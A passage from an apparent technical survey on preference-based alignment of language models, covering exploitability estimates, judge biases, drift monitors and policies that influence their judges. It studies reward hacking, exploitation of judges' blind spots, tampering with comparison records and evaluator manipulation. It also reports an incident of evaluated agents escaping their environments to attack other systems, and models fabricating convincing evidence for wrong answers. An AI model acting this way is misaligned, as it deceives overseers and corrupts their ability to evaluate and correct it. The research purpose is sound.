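A competitor can also hack the judge it is trained against. The even mixture of A, B and C has a learned exploitability of 0.1 only because D exploits an error in $\hat P$. A competitor trained against an independent judge may also win through that judge's errors. However a competitor was found, it provides a valid test if the people whose preferences count make the final comparisons. If they prefer its answers to the policy's 60% of the time, the policy's true exploitability is at least 0.1. A second model judge is a weaker check because it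 may share the first one's biases.

It is feasible to train a competitor against a frozen language model. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) did this in a game where two agents can cooperate or take advantage of each other. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps. The same approach failed against an agent trained to reward cooperation and punish its absence, and the learner ended up cooperating. This is encouraging, but there may still be a winning strategy that this learner didn't find.

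If both players pay the KL penalty, no training is necessary. Substituting the competitor's best reply, as Ahmed and colleagues do for their opponent, gives

$$\mathrm{Expl}_\tau(\pi) = \tau\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{P(y\succ\pi)/\tau}\big] + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tfrac12 ,$$

which samples from the reference and the policy are enough to estimate. But this number can be far below the exploitability without a penalty. Suppose that the policy equals the reference, and that all its responses tie except one, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and always beats the others. An unrestricted competitor gives that response every time, so the exploitability is almost 0.5. With $\tau=0.1$, the penalized version is only 0.013.

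### Lower bounds and sampling error

Exploitability is defined by the strongest of all competitors. A search covers only some of them, so even with exact win rates it gives only a lower bound. This bound can be far below the true value because a search can easily miss rare but strong responses. For example, a winning response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference has only a 0.6% chance of appearing among 64 samples.

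Sampling error biases the estimate in the other direction, upward. Suppose 64 candidates all truly tie with the policy, and each is compared with 16 of the policy's answers. The luckiest candidate will win about 78% of its comparisons on average, so a policy with no weakness appears to have an exploitability of 0.28. Noise also inflates the penalized formula. If each win rate comes from 16 comparisons, noise adds about 0.08 at $\tau=0.1$, because the exponential magnifies overestimates more than underestimates.

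The remedy is to choose the competitor with one set of comparisons and score it with another. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) splits its data this way, using half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure that action's payoff. The second score still needs a margin for error. If the chosen competitor wins 1,200 of 2,000 new comparisons, a one-sided 95% confidence limit puts its win rate above 0.58 and the policy's exploitability above 0.08.

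Small differences require many comparisons. To distinguish a win rate of 0.53 from 0.50 with a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, the number of independent comparisons is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\cdot 0.5 + 0.84\,\sqrt{0.53\cdot 0.47}}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}180.$$

With 1,000 comparisons, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. Distinguishing 0.51 from 0.50 takes nearly 20,000 comparisons. Repeated comparisons on one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts, so new prompts provide more information than extra samples on the same prompts.

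Picking the worst result from a pool of opponents also introduces selection bias. If a policy's true win rate is 0.5 against each of 13 opponents, and it plays 1,000 comparisons against each, its lowest observed win rate will average about 0.474. Correcting the test for 13 opponents increases the number of comparisons needed to detect a win rate of 0.53 from about 2,200 per opponent to about 3,900. Another option is to use the pool to pick the worst opponent, then collect new comparisons against that opponent alone.

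Averages over prompts can hide a weakness, however much data they include. Suppose a policy always answers A on one third of prompts, B on another third and C on the rest. It wins half its comparisons against "always A", "always B" or "always C", but a competitor that has learned which prompts get which answer beats it 70% of the time. Foster found an extreme case in a game where the two actions were equally good. Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the overall frequencies were even only because Foster had varied the order. To expose this kind of weakness, a competitor must be able to choose its response separately for each prompt.

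### The pairwise table of Munos and colleagues

In 2023, Munos and colleagues compared an early pool of this kind, made up of 14 summarization policies, using the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. The pool held the starting model, an RLHF baseline, a self-play policy, six versions of Nash-MD whose opponents mixed the current policy and the starting model in different proportions, a best reply trained against the starting model alone, and four policies from Nash-EMA. The table gives the worst result that each of six policies from the pool had against any of the other 13.

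| Policy | Worst win rate | Opponent | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.125 | 0.530 | Nash-MD, mixture 0.375 | 0 |
| Nash-MD, mixture 0.375 | 0.470 | Nash-MD, mixture 0.125 | 0.030 |
| Self-play | 0.408 | Nash-MD, mixture 0.125 | 0.092 |
| RLHF | 0.402 | Nash-MD, mixture 0.125 | 0.098 |
| Best reply to the starting model | 0.148 | RLHF | 0.352 |
| Starting model | 0.010 | RLHF | 0.490 |

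These bounds apply to PaLM 2's preferences and ignore sampling error. A policy's worst result can be far below its average. For example, RLHF wins 59% of its comparisons on average across the pool, but only 40% against the best Nash-MD policy.

The trained best reply also shows that a search can miss stronger opponents. It beats the starting model 94.3% of the time, which on its own would put the starting model's exploitability at 0.443 or more. The RLHF model, which was not trained specifically to beat the starting model, beats it 99.0% of the time. The best reply may have fallen short because it had a KL penalty and trained on a learned preference model instead of PaLM 2's verdicts.

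The pool contains a cycle: one of the averaged Nash-EMA policies beats RLHF (0.510), RLHF beats self-play (0.511), and self-play beats the Nash-EMA policy (0.512). These margins are so small that confirming each one would take well over 10,000 comparisons. The cycle doesn't affect the top of the table, because the Nash-MD policy with mixture 0.125 beats all three.

That policy's unbeaten record is weak evidence that it is close to an equilibrium. The lower bound on its exploitability is zero, but the same would be true of an unbeaten policy in any pool, even a poor one. All the policies began from the same model, so they may share weaknesses that none of them has learned to exploit. A single judge also scored them all. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was meant to illustrate the method, not to prove it superior.

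A pool can miss opponents that exploit a particular policy. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, beats human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), adversaries trained specifically against KataGo beat it, although most amateurs can beat those adversaries. After a patch protected KataGo from the first adversary, repeating the attack produced another. A pool ranked by general strength would have left out both adversaries.

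A pool of competitors is more informative if it includes policies trained for a different goal. Formenti and colleagues trained a policy only to give answers on which an ensemble of preference models would agree, whatever the alternative answer, rather than to win comparisons. A language-model judge still preferred it to a policy trained by the method of Munos and colleagues in 54.89% of comparisons. Apart from sampling error, the second policy's exploitability under that judge is therefore at least 0.049.

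### What recent papers measure

Few published papers seem to measure the exploitability of language models in the preference game. Many papers define exploitability, prove that an algorithm reduces it, and then report win rates. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) makes a small duality gap its learning goal. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves fast convergence to the equilibrium and evaluates its language models by their win rates against one another.

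Tiapkin and colleagues calculate exploitability in an artificial game with a limited number of actions. During training, it rises and falls for all the methods they compare with their own, which a self-play score would not show. For language models, they compare four policies using a judge that was not used in training. Their method's worst result is 0.534, against online DPO, with a 99.9% interval of ±0.017. This is good evidence that it beats its three rivals, but because none of them beats it, the lower bound on its exploitability is zero. The same table gives informative lower bounds for the rivals, about 0.03 for online DPO and 0.06 for online IPO.

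Horwitz and colleagues compare eight policies by their win rates on each prompt, pooled over opponents. They report both the overall mean and the average over the worst quarter of prompts, which reveals prompts on which a policy does badly. But exploitability depends on the strongest opponent, and pooling averages that opponent's results with the others'.

Foster directly measured the exploitability of six current language models in a different game, matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The models could choose whether to use a random number generator. An opponent who had learned a model's habits earned about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5. The gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were indistinguishable from zero. These are percentages of a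 payoff in dollars, so they do not convert directly into the exploitability of a preference game.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) reports exploitability within a population of opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Exploitability was 67.2 points for an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter model and 45.8 for one based on a 70-billion-parameter model. The best version of the paper's method, in which a language model writes strategies as computer programs, scored 25.2, with an uncertainty of 20.3. As with the summarization pool, an opponent from outside the population could exploit an agent by more than the reported figure.

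An estimate of exploitability also depends on the judge. In the summarization experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, comparing one pair of policies showed that the ordinary Nash policy's exploitability was at least 0.21 when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge, but gave no lower bound above zero when Nemotron 3 was the judge.

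## Watching for drift toward the judge's blind spots

In self-play, the policy and its opponent are copies of one model, and a single judge compares their answers. If the judge overrates some feature, such as padding, training makes that feature more common in both players' answers. Once both have it, neither gains an advantage from it, so the win rate returns to one half and the problem can no longer be seen in the comparisons.

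### How a flaw spreads to both players

Suppose A, B and C from the running example each come in a plain and a padded version. People dislike padding, so a padded answer's chance of beating a plain one is 0.1 lower than if both were plain. Under the judge, it is 0.1 higher. When both answers are plain or both are padded, the judge's probabilities match people's. The reference policy pads 10% of its answers, and A, B and C stay equally likely throughout training.

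| Share of padded answers | Judged win rate of a padded answer against the current policy | Self-play comparisons of padded with plain | Judged win rate over the reference | True win rate over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 18% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 50% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 18% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.59 | 0.41 |

A padded answer's judged win rate stays 0.1 above a plain answer's no matter how common padding becomes, so each update multiplies the odds of padding by the same factor. This happens even though a padded answer's lead over the policy's average answer shrinks to zero as padding spreads. Only a KL penalty counteracts the growth in padding. The policy doesn't have to target the judge deliberately.

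By the end, every training comparison is between two padded answers, and the judge agrees with people on all of them. Checking the judge only on the policy's current answers would therefore reveal no errors. But people prefer a plain A to those answers 60% of the time, so the policy's true exploitability is 0.1.

### What an opponent can expose

An opponent other than the policy itself helps if it lacks the policy's flaw and the judge penalizes that flaw. Suppose the policy always leaves out a warning that the judge would reward. Self-play never produces an answer with the warning, so the judge never compares the two versions. An earlier checkpoint or another model that includes the warning would win, and training on those comparisons could restore the warning.

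An opponent without the flaw has no advantage if the judge is indifferent to it. If the judge favours the flaw, as with padding, the better opponent loses, and adding its answers to the training data reinforces the flaw.

Comparing answers that differ in only one feature shows whether a judge favours it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed features such as bold text from answers and had several judges compare the versions with and without the feature, using 200 pairs for each. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with a list 75.8% and the one with a link 87.3%. A pairwise preference model of the kind that Ye and colleagues trained chose them 97%, 93.5% and 84.8% of the time, so dropping the reward assumption does not remove such biases.

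A judge's preference for bold text may partly match people's own, and only the difference between the two is an error in $\hat P$. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the winning answers and 4.5% of the losing ones. In GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The winning and losing answers also differed in other ways, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of bold text.

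### The re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization

GPT-4o had several roles when Tsai and colleagues re-implemented the practical version of DNO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and ran three iterations, each on a third of about 64,000 prompts. As in the original, each prompt had five answers from the current policy and one from a teacher model, here GPT-4o, which also rated all six. Answers rated 5 or 6 out of 6 became winners, paired with answers rated at least two points lower. When the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's, a one-point lead was enough.

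The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o as both the judge and the opponent. The length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

| Model | Stage | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Start | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Llama | Iteration 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
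| Llama | Iteration 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| Llama | Iteration 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Mistral | Start | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Mistral | Iteration 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 2,424 |
| Mistral | Iteration 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 5,365 |
| Mistral | Iteration 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

Llama's answers grew by 69%, and Mistral's became more than five times as long. Tsai and colleagues note that reward hacking would produce longer answers, though the increase doesn't prove that it happened.

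The length correction does not settle the question, because nobody has validated it for answers this long. In a separate set of Llama runs, the full procedure produced answers of 5,324 characters and a raw win rate of 41.8%, which the correction raised to 43.9%. Leaving GPT-4o's answers out of training halved the length and gave a raw win rate of 40.9%, which the correction lowered to 37.0%. The correction therefore widened the lead of the run with longer answers from 0.9 points to 6.9.

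The choice of opponent also affected the results. In the third iteration, Mistral's raw win rate rose from 13.5% to 18.5% against GPT-4o but fell from 40.2% to 37.9% against GPT-4-0613, an older model. Training on GPT-4o's answers may have made Mistral's answers resemble them, and the judge may score this resemblance differently depending on the opponent, but this explanation has not been tested. Xu and colleagues also found that model rankings depend on the fixed opponent. When they compared all 20 models with one another instead, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Using several opponents therefore measures progress more steadily, though it cannot correct a bias in the judge.

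The gains may come partly from the model's answers resembling those of GPT-4o, which wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, served as an opponent and judged the evaluation. A GPT-4o answer won in 23% to 67% of the training pairs, depending on the iteration. Each configuration ran only once, no people compared the answers, and the study did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences. The models are old, since the runs date from the second half of 2024, and the scores cannot be compared with the public leaderboard because of the choice of judge and opponents.

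### How much a judge favours its own students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge favours models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two student models on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with both students' teachers judging each pair.

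Let $W_{\text{own}}$ be a student's win rate when its own teacher judges, $W_{\text{other}}$ its win rate when the other teacher judges, and $\bar W$ the average of the two. The leakage score is

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}}-\bar W}{\bar W},$$

averaged over the two students. A student that wins 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other has a score of 20%. The table averages the results over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

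| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither favours its own student, or that both favour the same features. In the second case, a Llama judge would not be an independent check on GPT-4o, even though it comes from a different model family. The score also compares the judges only with each other, so it doesn't measure which one agrees more with people.

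Leakage increased with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data. The smallest students in each model family tested had the highest leakage scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features such as format. Tsai and colleagues cite scores of about 3–9% from the same work when the judge and teacher are different models in one family. The students in the main experiment learned by imitation, not self-play, so these figures cannot be used to correct the DNO results.

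Some failures of model judges are unrelated to family resemblance. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that giving the same irrelevant response to every question could achieve a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A high score therefore need not mean good answers, though this result does not imply that the DNO models exploited the benchmark.

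### Outside judges, matched lengths and fresh labels

A judge from another model family is useful only if it lacks the training judge's bias. Developers can test this in advance with pairs of answers that differ in one feature. In the padding example, the training judge picks the padded version of A over the plain one 60% of the time, while people pick it 40% of the time. An outside judge that also picks it 60% of the time would wrongly confirm that padding improves the answers. This test works even after the policy pads every answer, if someone can edit the padding out.

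Comparing answers at matched lengths shows whether the content has improved. Keeping only pairs of similar length would leave few pairs if one model's answers are five times as long as the other's, and those few may come from unusual prompts. Giving both models the same length limit keeps all the prompts but changes the task. In the padding example, the win rate at matched lengths is 0.50, so the judged gain over the reference came entirely from padding. But matching lengths also hides people's dislike of padding, which lowers the true win rate to 0.41, so people also need to compare the answers at their natural lengths.

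Fresh labels on current samples don't help if they come from the same biased judge. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data to which they had added pairs favouring bold text or lists, about 2% of the total. They then used it to label samples for DPO, either all at once or in three rounds of fresh samples, keeping the total number of labels the same. Training in rounds increased the use of bold text and lists much more. After the first round, with 20,000 prompts, the policy was already about as biased as one trained on all 60,000 at once. This judge was a scalar reward, but a biased preference model would create the same incentive.

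To detect drift, people need to compare the policy's current answers with answers from the reference policy or an earlier checkpoint. In the padding example, once the policy pads everything, new human labels on pairs of its own answers would agree with the judge. If people prefer the older answers 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons are enough to detect the difference from one half with 80% probability.

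Developers can correct the judge directly when someone has already identified the feature. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward in two parts and kept one part uncorrelated with the amount of bold text and the number of list items. This lowered the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy. Deleting every pair that contained such formatting removed 57% of the data and produced a less accurate model.

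### Monitoring several axes of preference

General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), the method of Umer and colleagues, uses the structure of the preference model to check for drift. The model is a preference embedding with three pairs of coordinates, each serving as an axis of quality. For each prompt, the policy generates eight answers. On each axis, the method averages how strongly each answer beats the other seven. It then rescales the three sets of scores to the same variance, so that no axis dominates, and adds them to decide which answers to reinforce.

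The monitor works with the variances before rescaling. Let $\alpha_l$ be axis $l$'s share of the total variance between answers, and $\alpha_l^{(0)}$ its share at the start of training. The drift is

$$D = \sum_l \alpha_l \log\frac{\alpha_l}{\alpha_l^{(0)}}.$$

If the shares start out equal and become 60%, 20% and 20%, the drift is 0.15. If they become 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.46. When the drift exceeds 0.2, a controller lowers the weight of axes whose share has grown, raises the weight of the others and strengthens the KL penalty. In the second case, a single adjustment lowers the first axis's weight from 1 to 0.45 and raises the other two to 1.27 each.

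Umer and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for five epochs with and without the controller, using preference models of two sizes. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for the length-controlled win rates.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 billion parameters | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
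| 8 billion parameters | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The controller prevented most of the later decline, but the drift value was a poor warning on its own. After epoch 3, the larger model's uncontrolled run had already lost three points, yet its drift was only 0.11, well below the threshold. When the threshold was lowered to 0.05, the controller also suppressed useful changes, and the win rate after three epochs was 52.4%, slightly worse than with no controller.

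The monitor cannot detect a feature that the preference model does not represent, and it can miss one that has already spread. Suppose padding had its own axis in the earlier example. The variance on that axis would be proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of padded answers, so if padding rose from 10% to 90% of answers, the measured drift would return to its starting value. If every answer became padded, the axis's share of the variance would fall to zero, and the controller would raise the axis's weight. Features that vary by degree, such as length, are less likely to be missed this way.

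### Searching for comparisons on which an ensemble disagrees

Preference models trained on different data may disagree where their training data give little guidance. Formenti and colleagues use this disagreement as the payoff in a leader-follower game. They measure it as the variance of five preference models' predictions for the two players' answers. The follower tries to maximize this variance, and the leader tries to minimize it.

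The aim is to find the adversarial triplets defined earlier, where the ensemble's average prediction picks the wrong winner and the true margin exceeds $\varepsilon$. Checking this requires the true preferences, so the search uses variance as a substitute. A comparison becomes a candidate for labelling if its variance is as high as the top 10% for the untrained policies.

Training raised the share of comparisons that were candidates from 10% to 33.7%, and the share that were both candidates and reversals from 4.4% to 9.6%. These shares are per generated comparison, but labels usually cost more than generation. Only 29.7% of the trained policies' candidates were reversals, whereas the published figures imply about 44% for the untrained policies. Among all comparisons, the reversal rate was 19.4% for the trained policies and 34.3% for the untrained ones. When labels are the main cost, it may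 therefore be better to generate many pairs with the untrained policies and label those with the highest disagreement. The trained policies could still find different errors, and the experiment did not test which errors matter more in later training.

The choice of search signal also matters. On a fixed set of comparisons, an average prediction close to one half was a better sign of error than high variance. In the game, however, the follower could get an average of exactly one half by copying the leader's answer, because every preference model treats identical answers as a tie. If the follower searches for high variance instead, copying gains nothing, because a copied pair has zero variance.

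The search can miss a mistake that all the models make. If their training labels all came from annotators who skimmed padded answers, all five might give D a 0.6 chance of beating A. The variance would then be zero, and the comparison would never become a candidate. Formenti and colleagues trained their five models on separate sets of prompts, but one language model had labelled all the sets. The candidates included only 49.2% of the trained policies' reversals. Labels from different groups of annotators would make shared errors less likely. It is still unknown whether retraining on the errors the search finds makes the preference models harder to exploit.

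### Gains that remain under a different judge

Some evidence suggests that self-play can improve answers without merely adapting to the training judge. Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the training judge with Llama 3.1 70B for the Llama policy and Mistral Large 2 for the Mistral policy. GPT-4o still judged the evaluation. The Llama policy kept 62% of its gain in length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o, and the Mistral policy kept 82%. But there is no record of which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, so GPT-4o's style may still have influenced the training.

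Umer and colleagues compared GPRL with SPPO and general preference optimization, two iterative methods that train on a policy's wins or preference scores against its own samples. Both used models trained on a public preference dataset. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results but did not provide the training signal. After three iterations, the length-controlled win rates were between 36% and 43%, up from 22.6% for the starting model.

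Preference embeddings, which can represent cycles, gave no advantage over Bradley-Terry rewards with SPPO or general preference optimization. With reward and preference models of 8 billion parameters, SPPO's win rate was 42.6% using the Bradley-Terry reward and 39.5% using the embedding, and its answers were 22% longer with the embedding. General preference optimization had a win rate of 40.4% using the Bradley-Terry reward and 39.0% using the embedding, and its answers were 65% longer with the embedding.

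Training does not always make answers longer, either. When Umer and colleagues applied GPRL to Qwen3-8B, the average answer length fell from about 3,100 to 2,186, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 52.4% to 63.8%. No people judged any of these results, and GPT-4 Turbo has strong format biases of its own, so part of the gains could come from biases it shares with the training models.

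## Checking whether the policy can influence the judge

So far we have assumed that the true preferences are fixed and that only the learned model of them can be wrong. But a response can change the judgment it receives. It can mislead the person who compares it with another response, change what that person wants later, or interfere with the record of the comparison. Training on comparisons removes the incentive for some of this influence, but not for influence that favours the policy's own answer.

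### Three kinds of influence

The first kind of influence misleads the judge about the response. For example, a program may pass the few tests an evaluator has time to write but fail most others. The evaluator's verdict is then wrong, even though their preference for a working program has not changed. Here $P$ describes the choices people would make after a full check, and $\hat P$ describes the choices they make in practice. As with annotators who skim padded answers, the error is in the human labels themselves.

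The second kind of influence lasts. After weeks of one-sided news recommendations, a reader may judge later articles differently, even ones that aren't misleading. The preference relation then becomes $P_\theta$, which depends on the person's current state $\theta$, including their beliefs, tastes and mood.

The third kind is tampering, where the judge chooses one response and the record shows the other. Suppose a response wins with probability $p$, but tampering records it as the winner with probability $t$, whatever the verdict. Its recorded win rate is $p + t(1-p)$. A response that people prefer 20% of the time then wins most recorded comparisons once $t$ exceeds 0.375. A better judge is not enough to prevent this, because the verdict may never reach the training data. Formenti and colleagues mention a related incident from July 2026, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their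 isolated environments and attacked another company's systems in pursuit of a higher score. The incident shows that agents can interfere with systems outside the task, although the evaluation did not use preference comparisons.

### What a comparison cancels

Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the judge's impression $s(y)$ of each response in place of the reward. The probability of choosing a response then depends only on the difference between the two impressions. If a cheerful response improves the judge's mood and raises both impressions by the same amount, it is no more likely to be chosen, although its rating would have gone up if it had been judged alone. Comparisons therefore remove the incentive that ratings create to improve the judge's mood, provided one person judges both responses in the same state of mind.

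A policy can still win more often by improving only the judge's impression of its own answer. If a false claim to have checked the sources raises $s(y)$ by 1, an answer that would otherwise tie wins 73% of the time.

A policy can also benefit from making the judge less discerning, even if its influence doesn't push the judge toward either answer. Suppose an answer is so full of jargon that people give up and choose at random. It then wins half its comparisons with every rival, so a policy that always gives it is a minimax winner under the recorded preferences. If people who understood the answer would choose it only 20% of the time, the policy's true exploitability is at least 0.3.

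### A game with one manipulative answer

Consider an honest answer H and a manipulative answer M. The judge prefers M with probability 0.7, but after a full check would prefer it with probability 0.2. For a policy that gives M a share $q$,

$$\mathrm{Expl}_{\hat P} = 0.2\,(1-q), \qquad \mathrm{Expl}_P = 0.3\,q.$$

The only equilibrium under $\hat P$ is $q=1$, where both players always manipulate. The self-play win rate is then one half, and a player who switched to H would win only 30% of the judged comparisons. The true exploitability of this equilibrium is 0.3.

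Fuller checks can remove the incentive to influence the judge. If they replace the quick verdict in a random share $c$ of comparisons, M's recorded win rate is $0.7-0.5c$, which falls below one half when $c$ exceeds 40%. Checking 10% is enough if each checked comparison counts more than six times as much as an unchecked one. Both figures depend on the policy being unable to tell which comparisons will get a full check.

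### When the influence lasts

Suppose answer N gives users what they want now, and answer S is meant to change their taste. At first, users prefer S to N with probability 0.4. After seeing S once, they prefer it to N with probability 0.8 from then on. In a single comparison, "always N" is the minimax winner.

Suppose the same user compares the answers of two systems in each of five turns. Against "always S", the policy "always N" wins 60% of the time in the first turn and 20% in each of the other four, for an average of 28%. Its exploitability over the five turns is 0.22, although it was zero in a single comparison. The one-shot guarantee assumes that the opponent's answer affects only the current comparison, but here that answer also determines which preference relation applies next.

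A policy that answers N until the user changes, and S afterwards, is unbeaten. Against "always S" it wins 60% of the time in the first turn and ties in the others, for an average of 52%. Both systems face the same changed user and this policy adapts to the change, so an opponent gains no lasting advantage from it. But the policy then satisfies whatever preferences the user has acquired, even if the user originally rejected them.

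In practice, competing systems usually talk to different people. After a few turns, users of S prefer S to N 80% of the time, while users of N still prefer N 60% of the time. These two win rates add up to 1.4, whereas antisymmetry requires 1, so the proof that the game's value is one half no longer applies. Because S shifts its users' preferences and N does not, pooling the two groups equally gives S a win rate of 60%, even though people who have used neither system prefer N 60% of the time.

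Extending the preference game to whole conversations does not solve this problem by itself. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) compares the final states of two conversations that start from the same prompt, so training can credit a clarifying question that leads to a better answer later. The paper proves that the regularized game has a unique equilibrium and that the proposed algorithm converges to it. The model of the environment can include the user's changing replies, but the relation that compares finished conversations stays fixed. The proof therefore does not apply if each conversation also changes the person who judges it. Cai and colleagues likewise distinguish adapting to an opponent over repeated rounds from adapting to changing human values, which requires a model of how those values evolve.

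### Preferences before, after or on reflection

If responses can change preferences, someone has to decide which preferences count as true. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers, using rewards that change with a person's state. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 because Bob objects, but the content converts him, and each later exposure gives +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, converting him is optimal over any period longer than two steps.

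Judging the policy by the person's preferences from before the interaction respects what they agreed to and seems to remove the reward for changing those preferences. This works in Bob's case if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, then by that standard the system should keep him one, and even convert him back if he later changes his mind. Initial preferences can also reward changing the person, as in another example from Carroll and colleagues. Derek wants to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and by his initial preferences the system should push him into it and keep him there. Retraining on fresh judgments may not help either, because once Bob has been converted, he asks for more of the same.

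The preferences a person holds after the interaction can reflect experience. For example, a student may come to value demanding exercises that seemed pointless at first. But if only the final preferences count, any method that leaves the person satisfied is acceptable, including manipulation. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles judging by final preferences, because annotators compare answers after reading them.

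The numbers alone are not enough to decide between these two views, because a shift from 0.4 to 0.8 in favour of S could describe either the student or Bob. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the influence in their examples can seem desirable when the same mathematics is given a different story.

A third option is to use the preferences people would endorse on reflection. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) bases this on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, people may have prejudiced instincts they wish they did not have. Reflection can therefore count against both an initial preference and a later one.

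However, reflection may not give a single answer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning new facts from a change of values, after which the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) adds that some changes are random variation. It suggests weighting judgments differently when a change is legitimate and using methods that tolerate noise when it is random. Applying this advice requires knowing which kind of change occurred.

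*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) turns reflective endorsement into a constraint that the person's dissatisfaction with what happened must be below a set limit at the end of the interaction. But the person's final preferences determine this dissatisfaction, so a system could meet the constraint by making the person easy to satisfy. The paper therefore combines it with other constraints, including limits on manipulation.

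A cautious alternative is to require that a policy be at least as good as inaction under every preference the person could come to have. If answering N counts as inaction in the example with N and S, any policy that sometimes gives S fails this test, because the person initially prefers N to S. Carroll and colleagues, who propose the test, acknowledge that inaction may be the only policy that passes. Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often favour doing nothing, and that influence is neither avoidable nor always bad. Tutoring, for example, is useful only if it changes the student. Still, the test identifies disagreements between preference relations that someone other than the system needs to resolve. When all the relations favour the same policy, no such decision is necessary.

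### Experiments on misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on a reward makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the reward came either from a model trained on judgments of similar answers or from one trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, it depended on passing the two easiest tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten for each program, without knowing which model had produced it. The false positive rate is how often evaluators accepted an incorrect output, counting only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

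| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

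The set-up weakens these results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the excerpts lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no story, so they could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it against the story. After fixing these problems and switching to a newer base model, Chandna and colleagues found that training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain models in the other two settings. The original results still show that people accepted more of these models' errors, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens when the policy and the reward model have the information they need.

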